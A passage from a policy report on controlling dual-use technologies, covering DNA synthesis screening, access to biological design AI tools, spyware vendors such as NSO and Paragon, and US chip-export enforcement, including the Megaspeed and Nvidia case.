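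Screening shorter pieces would help but produce more false alarms, because a short piece is more likely to also occur in harmless genes. Another approach is to judge an order as a whole. Tin Tức TTXVN's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* reports that a tool from Ben-Gurion University separated safe from disguised orders without error in the researchers' own test data. Real orders will be messier, and the tool can assess only what one supplier receives.

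A clearing house could link orders placed with different suppliers, as in the scheme for rented computing power. But a drug company's orders can reveal what it is developing, so each supplier would send a coded version of the order instead of the sequence.

An ordinary code would not be secure enough, because a thief who knew how it worked could encode the sequences that a drug company was likely to order and look for matches. The code should instead depend on a secret key divided among several organisations, so that none can test guesses alone. SecureDNA, a free screening service that Esvelt helped to found, already uses this kind of cryptography to check orders without its operators reading them. Extending the method from single orders to shared records would also require suppliers to agree on how to identify a customer.

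#### Resellers and contract laboratories

A reseller creates a simpler version of the problem, because the manufacturer may see only the reseller's name. Under US guidance, resellers should verify each recipient and keep records of transfers, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a US health department page. The November policy lets manufacturers, providers and resellers meet their duties individually or jointly, so they can agree that the company that deals directly with the customer will do the checking. That saves work, but the manufacturer then depends on an intermediary that loses money when it refuses a sale.

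Contract laboratories are further outside the rules. They carry out experiments for clients and buy the DNA themselves, so the supplier sees a respectable laboratory with a good reason to order and may never learn that the client exists. Automation could make their services more widely available. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, although people still had to keep the laboratory running.

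Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on contract research organisations, automated laboratories and physical materials such as live pathogens. The obvious rule is that a contract laboratory should check its clients as thoroughly as a DNA supplier does, and tell the supplier whom an unusual order is for. The laboratory can do this because it has to understand an experiment to perform it, whereas a DNA supplier usually has only the sequence and the customer's own account of its use.

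### Machines that move synthesis to the user

Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the customer's laboratory. They save researchers days of waiting and keep confidential designs in the building, but they also remove the supplier that would have checked each order. The manufacturer can verify who buys the machine, but not what a student or a later owner will make with it.

The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines and encouraged manufacturers to build in screening. The new policy is stricter, requiring that machines bought by grant recipients run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. NTI says that limited offline use has to meet conditions verified by NIST. Authorising each job is much like the renewable permits proposed for AI chips.

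A failure of the system would do less harm here than with chips, because a laboratory can wait or order DNA from a commercial supplier. But the owner has the machine and plenty of time to tamper with it. A manufacturer could check for tampering during maintenance, or refuse to sell supplies to an owner whose machine had stopped reporting.

Machines already in laboratories are a bigger gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, also quoted by 王, points out that the policy applies only to new machines. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back. Monrad and colleagues think existing machines must be secured to reach their targets, but say that as far as they can tell, nobody works on this full-time.

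Gronvall also notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. She calls screening one tool among many and wants more funding for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

### Access to biological design tools

Some developers limit who can use biological design tools, to try to prevent misuse before anyone orders DNA. These tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein structures or genomes, that propose new sequences or predict how a molecule will behave. Unlike the chatbots that vetted biologists can use with fewer restrictions, most design tools come from academic groups or small companies, and many run on a laboratory's own computers.

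The result is a field in which openness is the norm. The table describes what developers made available when they released four well-known tools.

| Tool | What outsiders could get | What the developer held back |
|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion, which designs proteins (University of Washington) | Code and weights | Nothing essential |
| Evo 2, which models genomes (Arc Institute and partners) | Code, weights and training data | Genomes of viruses that infect people, other animals and plants, left out of training |
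| ESM3, which designs proteins (EvolutionaryScale) | Weights of a small version | Larger versions; the small one also had less training data on viruses and toxins |
| AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures (Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs) | A web service, later the code | Weights, except for academic researchers who apply |

Developers sometimes withhold weights for reasons other than safety. AlphaFold 3, for example, is commercially valuable, and Isomorphic Labs uses it to develop drugs. Leaving dangerous data out of training is closer to a pure safety measure, and everyone can still download the model. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, so the omission makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it.

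A developer has more control over a tool it hosts. NTI has proposed managed access, in which the developer matches the conditions of use to a tool's potential for harm. Under a tiered scheme of this kind, a program that predicts the shape of ordinary proteins would stay open to everyone. A tool with some potential for misuse might require users to register and say where they work. The few most worrying tools would run only on the developer's machines, for vetted users whose institutions take responsibility for them, and the developer would record what those users did.

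The same method can protect research findings. The scientists who ran the 2025 test of screening software published their main results but left sensitive data with IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation that vets anyone who requests the data. Companies could get the data they needed to repair their software without it becoming public.

#### Does restriction slow the defenders?

Many scientists object that these tools are most useful for defence. Researchers use them to design vaccines, antibodies and diagnostic tests, often urgently, and a laboratory that can't download a tool can't easily adapt it or check the developer's claims. If 1,000 laboratories each lose two weeks waiting for approval, the total is about 38 years of work. The delay would probably be worst for researchers in poorer countries, because foreign reviewers wouldn't know their institutions.

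In 2024, more than 170 scientists who work on protein design signed commitments that included a promise to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. They argued that the benefits of current tools far outweighed the potential for harm. David Baker, the Nobel laureate who helped organise the statement, also signed the 2026 letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. On this view, it is better to leave design unrestricted and control the step that turns a design into a molecule.

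Supporters of managed access reply that they want to restrict only a handful of tools, and that a hosted tool can still serve a vaccine laboratory within minutes once the laboratory has been vetted. They also doubt that screening is enough on its own, because better design tools make it easier to produce sequences that are not on any list. A study from Stanford and the Arc Institute, published in *Science* in August 2026, shows how far design has advanced. In the study, AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, though these infect only bacteria and might lead to new treatments.

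The two sides disagree more about how many tools are dangerous enough to restrict, and how soon anyone can tell, than about principle. Developers have to decide whether to restrict a tool before publishing it, when there is the least evidence about what it can do. Managed access comes too late for tools already in circulation, where the realistic options are to improve screening and to keep dangerous designs from reaching a company that will make them. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a federal policy, issued in July, that also makes researchers, institutions and funders accountable for assessing and reporting high-risk work. The policy covers some of the people a DNA supplier would otherwise have to judge alone, but an individual working privately has no institution to assess their work.

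## Spyware and intrusion tools: when the approved customer is the problem

Spyware secretly takes data from a person's phone or computer. Unlike DNA suppliers, the companies that sell it rarely have trouble identifying their customers, because most are governments. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. It can read messages, follow a phone's location and switch on its microphone and camera, sometimes without the owner clicking on anything. NSO says it sells Pegasus for use against terrorists and serious criminals, but some customers have used it against journalists, lawyers and political opponents.

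Thailand's narcotics police bought Pegasus for 247.5 million baht from their 2014 budget, according to The Thaiger, a Thai news site. They told a court that they used it against drug crime and stopped in October 2020, when they could not afford to renew the licence. Between then and November 2021, somebody infected the phones of at least 30 people in Thailand with Pegasus, mostly activists, academics and lawyers involved in pro-democracy protests. Citizen Lab, a spyware research group at the University of Toronto, worked with two partner organisations to confirm the infections but could not identify the agency responsible.

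Checking the buyer's identity would not have protected these 30 people. The police were a real agency with a lawful purpose, and if a second Thai agency carried out the attacks, it could presumably have passed the same check. To catch the misuse, NSO would have had to know whose phones its customer was attacking.

### How governments license spyware

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added intrusion software to their common list of dual-use goods. They defined it as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and that also takes data, changes data or makes the device run someone else's instructions. They controlled the systems that create, deliver and operate such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Otherwise, a victim who crossed a border with an infected phone might have been exporting a controlled item.

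Security researchers objected that they do much the same things as spyware makers. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes code that exploits it and sends the code to the company responsible for fixing it. If that company is abroad, sending the code could have required an export licence, and the flaw would have stayed unfixed while officials considered the application. When BIS proposed a US version of the control in 2015, researchers and software companies protested so strongly that the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

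In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to report vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed some vague wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". These changes met the researchers' main complaint, but they do little about misuse by governments, because each country still decides for itself which customers deserve a licence.

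NSO says it sells only to foreign governments, with the approval of Israel's Defence Ministry. Politis' *H Meta κατηγορεί τον δημιουργό του Pegasus για νέες επιχειρήσεις υποκλοπών* names Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Poland among the countries widely known to have abused Pegasus. If NSO's account is right, the ministry approved the sales to all four.

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation includes an explicit human-rights test. Even if a surveillance tool is not on the control list, an exporter needs a licence once its national authority warns that the customer may intend to use the tool for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that discovers such an intention through its own checks must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

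The test gives exporters a reason to check a customer's record as well as its identity. But it depends on national authorities that may want the sale to go ahead, and it covers exports from the EU, not what member states do with tools they already have. HotNews.ro's *De la spart telefoane, la păzit secrete de stat* reports that Citizen Lab counted at least 65 people connected with the Catalan independence movement who had been targeted or infected with spyware, including a member of the European Parliament.

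### NSO's promises and its record

NSO has long said that it vets its customers and can cut them off. By its own account, it disconnected five customers for misuse between 2016 and 2021, losing $100 million, and dropped five others over wider human-rights concerns. Villpress' *NSO Group’s 2025 Transparency Report Draws Criticism* says that NSO reported six more suspensions or terminations for 2022–2023, which cost it $57 million, but left such figures out of its 2025 report. Outsiders can't easily check these numbers. If they are accurate, NSO sometimes acted on misuse, but they don't show how often it failed to.

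In 2021 an international group of news organisations reported that Pegasus customers had spied on journalists, politicians and activists in several countries. That November, BIS added NSO and Candiru, another Israeli spyware company, to the Entity List, as the US Commerce Department announced in *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021). According to ITPro's *US sanctions Israeli NSO Group for selling spyware*, the US government had determined that both companies supplied tools to foreign governments that used them to target officials, journalists, activists, academics and embassy workers.

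The listing restricts what NSO can receive from the United States but not what it can sell. SpyLedger (2026) points out that the listing doesn't freeze NSO's assets or forbid all dealings with the company. It has still hurt NSO's finances, partly because banks and business partners tend to avoid a company on a US blacklist.

WhatsApp had already sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 devices. NSO argued that it wasn't responsible because its government customers chose the targets. Engadget's *Judge finds spyware-maker NSO Group liable for attacks on WhatsApp users* reports that federal judge Phyllis Hamilton rejected this defence and found that NSO had broken US hacking law. She also penalised the company for repeatedly failing to hand over evidence, including Pegasus's source code.

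In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages and $444,000 in compensation. Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, reports that in October Judge Hamilton ruled the punitive award excessive and cut it to $4 million, so NSO owed about $4.4 million in total. She also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users.

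The reduction matters for NSO's incentives. The six customers it dropped in 2022–2023 were worth $57 million, or $9.5 million each on average, so cutting off one customer of that size would cost it about twice as much as losing this lawsuit. The original award equaled the value of about 18 such customers.

### NSO in December 2026

The order barring NSO from targeting WhatsApp has been hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, citing 23 new accounts that its investigator linked to NSO. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reports that Hamilton refused in October because WhatsApp had not provided clear and convincing evidence. WhatsApp had withheld details of its detection methods so that spyware companies could not learn to avoid them.

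People targeted by NSO's customers have an even harder time in court. Staff of El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, say someone used Pegasus against them at least 226 times in 2020 and 2021. They asked a court to make NSO name the customer. A judge in California dismissed their case on 30 September 2026 because they had not shown that it belonged there (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*). They plan to appeal.

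NSO also has new owners, a group of investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds. *Pegasus creator NSO Group reboots under new ownership, eyes US market* (Jacobs) quotes NSO's new chairman, David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, as saying it is now "a far more careful company". Friedman hopes to sell to American police forces, but NSO was still on the Entity List in June 2026 and doesn't appear to have left it since. It has lobbied hard to get off the list, and *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) calculates that it spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024. This is more than it owes WhatsApp, which suggests that NSO cares more about access to the American market than about the damages.

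Recent findings from Serbia also count against Friedman's claim. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) concludes with high confidence that the phone of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade, was hacked with Pegasus that year. Đokić had supported student protests against the government. NSO has promised to end relationships that lead to serious wrongdoing but did not reply to questions about this case (The Times of Israel, *Serbian opposition figure targeted with Israeli-made spyware, research group says*). It isn't publicly known which agency hacked the phone or whether NSO has acted.

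### Paragon's break with Italy

Paragon, another Israeli vendor, presented itself as the careful alternative to NSO. Its contracts forbid customers to use its spyware, Graphite, against journalists or civil society. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users that they had been targeted with Graphite. The targets included Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini, who co-founded a charity that rescues migrants at sea. In February the press reported that Paragon had ended its contract with Italy.

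In June an Italian parliamentary committee concluded that the intelligence services had lawfully used Graphite against Casarini, but found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato. Paragon then said it had offered Italy a way to check whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and had ended the contracts because Italy declined. Italian officials considered such a check too invasive and disputed Paragon's account of how the relationship ended. Days later, Citizen Lab reported finding traces of Graphite on the phone of another Fanpage journalist.

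The committee also said that each use of Graphite leaves an entry in a log that the customer can't delete, but the log is on the customer's own server, where Paragon can't read it. Paragon could end the contract, but it therefore needed Italy's help to establish whether Italy had broken it. Paragon also had a strong commercial reason to look strict, because it had been selling to the US government. The case still shows that a vendor can give up a European government as a customer, which NSO's critics had reason to doubt.

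### Resellers and new names

Many companies stand between the people who write spyware and those who use it. In *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024), the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, mapped 435 companies and individuals connected with the market across 42 countries. Only 49 were vendors. The others included suppliers, partner firms, subsidiaries, holding companies and investors. A 2025 update highlighted resellers and brokers, which can hide the connection between a vendor and a buyer.

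A local reseller has legitimate uses because it knows the procurement rules and the officials. But when a government buys spyware through a reseller, journalists who search the purchasing records may find only a company with no obvious link to spyware.

Vendors also change their names. Candiru has used several, and Portfolio's *Kattintás nélkül is támadhat kémprogram online reklámon keresztül* (2026) reports that it is now called Integrity Labs. Citizen Lab linked Candiru's spyware to attacks on at least 45 devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera in 2024 and 2025, three to four years after the United States listed the company. The attackers delivered the spyware through online advertisements run by a different company, Discover-Tech.

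A listed company that changes its name is still subject to export restrictions, but a supplier that searches for the new name may not find it on the list. If the founders start a separate company instead, BIS has to discover the connection and list that company too. Even if the suspended Affiliates Rule were in force, it would cover the new company only if a listed party owned at least half of it.

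Sanctions on individuals can follow them from one company to the next. In 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned several people connected with Intellexa, a group of companies that sells the Predator spyware under one name. MeriTalk's *Treasury Removes Sanctions on Spyware-Linked Executives* reports that the Treasury removed three of them from the list on 30 December 2025 without explaining why. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab asked whether the three had really left the business.

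### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree on how governments and companies should behave in this market. Its main results so far are a voluntary code of practice for states and voluntary guidelines for industry.

| | Code for states (April 2025) | Industry guidelines (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 27 states | 14 states, of which 12 also support the code |
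| Customer checks | Governments explore stronger know-your-customer rules for their vendors | Companies check the buyer, its beneficial owners and the risk of abuse |
| Limits on use | Export licences name a specific end user and a lawful purpose | Contracts forbid resale or transfer without approval |
| Response to misuse | Governments consider prosecutions, financial restrictions and help for victims | Companies stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk |
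| Penalties for ignoring it | None | None |

*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025) is firmest on licensing, where it says officials should consider the risk of internal repression. Many of its other commitments go no further than "exploring opportunities". Its supporters include the United States and several countries that have had spyware scandals, such as Poland, Greece and Hungary. Israel, which licenses NSO's exports, has not signed, and neither have Spain and Cyprus.

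Support for the industry guidelines was weaker. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 43 countries attended the November conference but only 14 endorsed the guidelines. Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware* lists the 14, which include Italy but not Greece or Hungary. Civil-society groups had asked for mandatory kill switches that would let vendors disable their products remotely. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) quotes Natalia Krapiva of the digital-rights group Access Now, who called the guidelines the product of "often contradicting views".

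Some critics think the Pall Mall Process makes matters worse. In Panagiotopoulos's (2026) *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, the legal scholar Fionnuala Ní Aoláin argues that the process encourages governments to treat spyware as normal. Others have complained that Britain and France want to restrict other countries' access while promoting their own industries. Alexandra Paulus, a security researcher in Berlin, is more positive, because drafting the code started new debates inside governments. That is a real but small achievement, and Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center notes that nobody has a clear way to track what countries do at home.

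### Whether police need these tools

Supporters of lawful interception argue that police need spyware. Criminals use end-to-end encrypted messaging apps, so a traditional wiretap reveals very little, and an officer with a warrant has to read the messages on the phone itself. Most countries can't build a tool for this, and British intelligence believes that about 100 have bought intrusion tools or services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial Cyber Intrusion* quotes a description of these tools and services as "an essential part of many countries' toolkits" against serious crime.

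Chatham House (2024) accepts that many states buy these tools instead of developing their own, but finds that they frequently use them in ways that violate human-rights law. Spyware exposes much more than a wiretap does, including years of photographs, messages and contacts, some of them belonging to people nobody suspects. Vendors also need flaws that phone makers haven't fixed, and keeping those flaws secret makes everyone who owns the same phone less safe.

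The argument that police need spyware is persuasive for sales to a country where independent judges approve each target and can examine the records afterwards. It is much weaker where the agency that wants to watch a journalist also decides whether it may. Limiting the licence to "serious crime" does little there, because the government can accuse the journalist of one.

### Giving end-use conditions some force

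A vendor first needs evidence of how the customer uses the tool. Developers of restricted cyber models can monitor requests on their own machines, but police forces have good reasons not to let a foreign company see whom they are investigating. One compromise would be to keep a tamper-proof log on the customer's server and let an independent reviewer open it after a credible complaint. A customer that refused the review would lose the product under the terms of the contract. Roughly this happened between Paragon and Italy in 2025, but only after WhatsApp had found the spyware attacks.

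The vendor must also be able to cut the customer off. Spyware makers can do this more easily than chip sellers, because Apple and Google keep fixing the flaws that spyware depends on, and a customer that stops receiving updates gradually loses access to phones. A built-in kill switch would work faster. However, each customer may be worth millions of dollars a year, so a vendor that can cut one off may still prefer not to look closely at the evidence.

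That leaves governments, which can refuse or withdraw an export licence. In November 2021, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel had cut its list of countries to which companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. So a government can act quickly when it wants to, but it may hesitate when the customer is an ally or the vendor is a national success. Governments that buy spyware have some influence too. A 2023 presidential order effectively bars US agencies from buying Pegasus, and Stars and Stripes reported in May 2025 that the Trump administration had no plans to rescind it. For a company that wants American police forces as customers, losing that market could cost far more than $4.4 million.

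## Penalties, inspectors and the supplier's own incentives

A penalty deters a company only if the company has something to lose and expects to be caught, and many of the people who divert chips meet neither condition.

### When diversion pays

Suppose a diverter gains *G* if the scheme succeeds and loses *F* if the authorities catch it, which they do with probability *p*. Its expected profit is (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *F*. Diversion stops paying once

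*p* > *G* / (*G* + *F*).

If an offender stands to gain $30 million and the government can collect a $200 million penalty, *p* has to exceed 13% (30/230). If the offender is a shell company with only $5 million to lose, *p* has to exceed 86% (30/35). Doubling the shell company's fine doesn't lower that threshold, because the company still has only $5 million to lose.

Prison is a better threat to the people behind a shell company. If the owner would give up $50 million to avoid a long sentence, *F* rises to $55 million and the threshold falls to 35%. But a US sentence is a much weaker threat to someone who avoids arrest, like the fugitive defendant in the Super Micro case.

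Governments can also penalise the supplier, which usually has assets, an address and a reputation. This is the main economic argument for supplier liability. But a penalty reduces diversion only if the supplier could have prevented it. Otherwise, the penalty only makes selling chips more expensive.

### What the law allows and what companies pay

An individual who deliberately breaks US export law faces up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026) reports that David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February that these sums are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". The law on military exports allows up to $1.2 million per violation.

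A maximum fine based on the sale price deters sellers with high profit margins less than those with low margins. If the fine is twice the price, a server maker that earns 10% on each sale loses money on diversion once the authorities catch about 5% of cases (0.1/2.1). For a chip designer that earns 70%, they would have to catch about 26% (0.7/2.7). Both margins are illustrative.

The largest recent settlement is with Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chipmaking equipment. It shipped machines to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a Chinese company on the Entity List. In February 2026 it agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum and the second-highest penalty in the history of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the bureau's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). In July 2025, BIS had imposed a $95 million penalty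 on Cadence Design Systems, which sold chip-design tools to listed Chinese parties.

| Company | What it sold without a licence | Value | Civil penalty | Penalty ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking machines to a listed Chinese company | $126 million | $252 million | 2.0 |
| Bosch | Sensors and car software to Huawei | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 0.5 |
| Container Manufacturing | Machine parts to a Russian can factory | $265,000 | $1 million | 3.8 |
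| Plexon | Brain-recording systems to a Chinese military institute | $180,000 | $1.7 million, suspended | 9.4 |

Bosch paid a quarter of the maximum penalty after reporting itself and cooperating, as Mondaq's *Bosch Agrees To Pay $36 Million Penalty To BIS For Unauthorized Shipments* explains. The two small companies could be fined more than twice the value of their sales because the limit per violation applied instead of the one based on sales value. Plexon's eight shipments allowed a fine of up to about $3 million, but it will pay nothing if it passes an outside audit and commits no further violations for five years, according to Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Export Control Risks For Medical And Research Technology*.

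These companies seem quite different from the calculating diverter in the formula. Applied Materials (2026) attributes its shipments to a misunderstanding of the rules. Fisher-Owens, a lawyer quoted by the risk-data company Kharon, says that some of the recent violations came from ignorance of the law. A large fine can still persuade such companies to hire compliance staff, but we can learn little from that about whether fines deter smugglers. Applied Materials' penalty also came more than three years after its last unlawful shipment, a long delay for anyone whose pay depended on that year's sales.

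BIS's cases are also easier to prove when the seller's own files show where the goods went. Lambda Research, a software company that paid $2 million in October 2026, sold through distributors in Japan and China, but the transaction documents named the final customer, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026). Some violations involved updates that Lambda kept supplying after BIS had listed the customer. After Container Manufacturing's bank refused to process payments linked to its Russian buyer, the company asked the buyer whether it would reissue its orders in a partner's name, according to Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Russia Export Control Risks For EAR99 Items*. A seller that never learned the final customer's name would have left investigators much less evidence.

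Civil and criminal penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to the *Annual Report to Congress* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). But Cadence's $95 million made up 88% of the $108 million in civil penalties for the 2025 fiscal year, and the other 52 civil cases averaged about $250,000 each. BIS counts 65 criminal convictions that year, but these include people who sent guns to Mexico or supplied drones for drug smuggling, so the total is a poor measure of how many chip smugglers were convicted.

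### How many inspectors there are

Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, gave Congress figures for its enforcement arm in July and asked for a large increase.

| | 2026 fiscal year | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Torres (2026), a trade lawyer, puts the enforcement part of the request at $255 million, perhaps because she counts fewer activities. Congress may not provide either sum. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security requested $303 million for the whole agency in 2026, but Torres reports that Congress provided $235 million. According to the same submission, enforcement officers were handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each.

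More funding alone may not be enough. GAO, the congressional audit office, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 and its positions rose from 403 to 585, but that the agency had no long-term workforce plan.

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, covering every kind of dual-use good. Only 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 565 for each of these pre-licence checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) found that officers check less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year.

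If officers chose shipments at random and always detected diversion in the ones they checked, checking 1% of shipments would make *p* 1%. That is far below the 13% needed to deter even the offender with $200 million to lose. Officers do better because they choose their targets, but most of the information they need to choose well has to come from banks, suppliers, journalists and people inside the schemes.

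Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argues that extra agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). His argument has some support, since export enforcement cost $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year and brought in $192 million in penalties, plus $81 million in forfeitures. However, an agency that has to justify its budget with fines has a reason to pursue solvent companies that made mistakes rather than shell companies that can't pay, even though the shell companies may be more dangerous.

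### Paying people to report diversion

Smuggling servers requires many people to repack the boxes, change the labels, sign the lease and move the money. Suppose 30 people know enough about a scheme to report it, and each has a 1% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). A reward that raised each person's chance to 3% would increase this to 60%, which is well above the threshold for a diverter with assets but short of the 86% needed for the shell company.

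The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that the government collects because of their information. On a penalty the size of Applied Materials', the reward would be between $25 million and $76 million. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

An informant's share of the fine is worth little if the offender has no money, so the reward would be weakest where fines also fail. A fund that pools part of every export penalty could pay for those tips too. Rewards would attract mistaken and malicious reports, and officers who already have 19 leads each would need help sorting them. Warehouse workers in Malaysia or Taiwan may care more about protection from their employer than about a payment that could take years to arrive, and a US law can't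 give them much of that protection at home.

### Megaspeed and who had reason to look

Suppliers and governments may hold better information than any whistleblower but have little reason to act on it. Nvidia, for example, said it had counted the chips held by Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. By November 2025 Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other buyer in South-East Asia, according to Bloomberg figures in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. That is about 38 times the 2026 budget of BIS's enforcement arm.

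The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. That month BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took over the case as a criminal investigation. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists no public charges or court filings as of 1 December 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

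Jensen Huang says Nvidia banned Megaspeed because it blocked inspections. The timing suggests the government's request for records may also have played a part. Either way, the ban came after about two years of very large orders.

The ban also came only from Nvidia. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on a conservative political site, quotes the former official Chris McGuire as saying that Megaspeed kept buying chips after the ban and asking whether the ban covered its subsidiaries. A server maker that doesn't know about Nvidia's private list can sell to a banned customer in good faith, whereas an Entity List entry is public and binds every seller.

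Commerce did not add Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's ban. Ten days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly that the company was still not on it. Megaspeed knew about the investigation once agents had interviewed its chief executive, so the risk of alerting a suspect, which is sometimes a good reason to delay a listing, can't explain much of this delay.

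Diplomatic concerns are a more likely explanation, though nobody has shown that they decided this case. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* carries a Reuters report that the administration had held back listings for more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Before Megaspeed, Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025.

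#### Nvidia's account

Members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang in private on 1 December and in a Senate hearing on 3 December. They interviewed Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, between the two sessions. Huang told senators that Nvidia had complied with the law and that smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer". His description of the chips' route fits many diversion cases, but it fits Megaspeed poorly because Nvidia had made that company an official cloud partner.

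The interviews left it unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for compliance. The Standard (2026) reports that, according to the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks, Huang named Teter, but Teter said it wasn't really him. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had controls suited to a maker of video-game chips. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness". If he is right, Nvidia had the problem that the knowledge standard is meant to prevent.

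Huang also had a conflict of interest. The Korea Times reports that he did not tell Nvidia's board or the government about his personal relationship with Alice Huang. An employee who had doubts about Megaspeed would have been questioning a customer with close ties to the chief executive, perhaps without knowing about those ties.

Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* adds that the chief security officer now reports directly to Huang. Reporting to him gives security more weight against the sales department but doesn't help when the chief executive himself has a conflict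 of interest. The board committee is more promising if compliance staff can go to it without his permission and it can stop a sale.

#### Criticism of the Commerce Department

Senators of both parties criticised Commerce as well as Nvidia. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said the department still had to explain why the listing took so long, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). According to the transcript published by Hendrix, Elizabeth Warren told the hearing that Commerce had cleared Nvidia's exports and "reportedly muzzled investigators". The muzzling claim seems to refer to press reports, based on unnamed sources, that Teter contacted the investigators in August 2025 and that Commerce later paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and an agency may well pause an inquiry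 to avoid interfering with a criminal one.

Teter's testimony raised another question about Commerce's independence. According to a House committee summary, he said the department had shown Nvidia its proposed conditions for H200 sales to China. Nvidia then collected edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese buyers, and Teter joined a call with US agencies to explain the buyers' position. Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether this influenced the final conditions. Regulators often consult industry, and buyers can point out conditions that won't work, but these conditions were meant to stop the same buyers from passing computing power to others.

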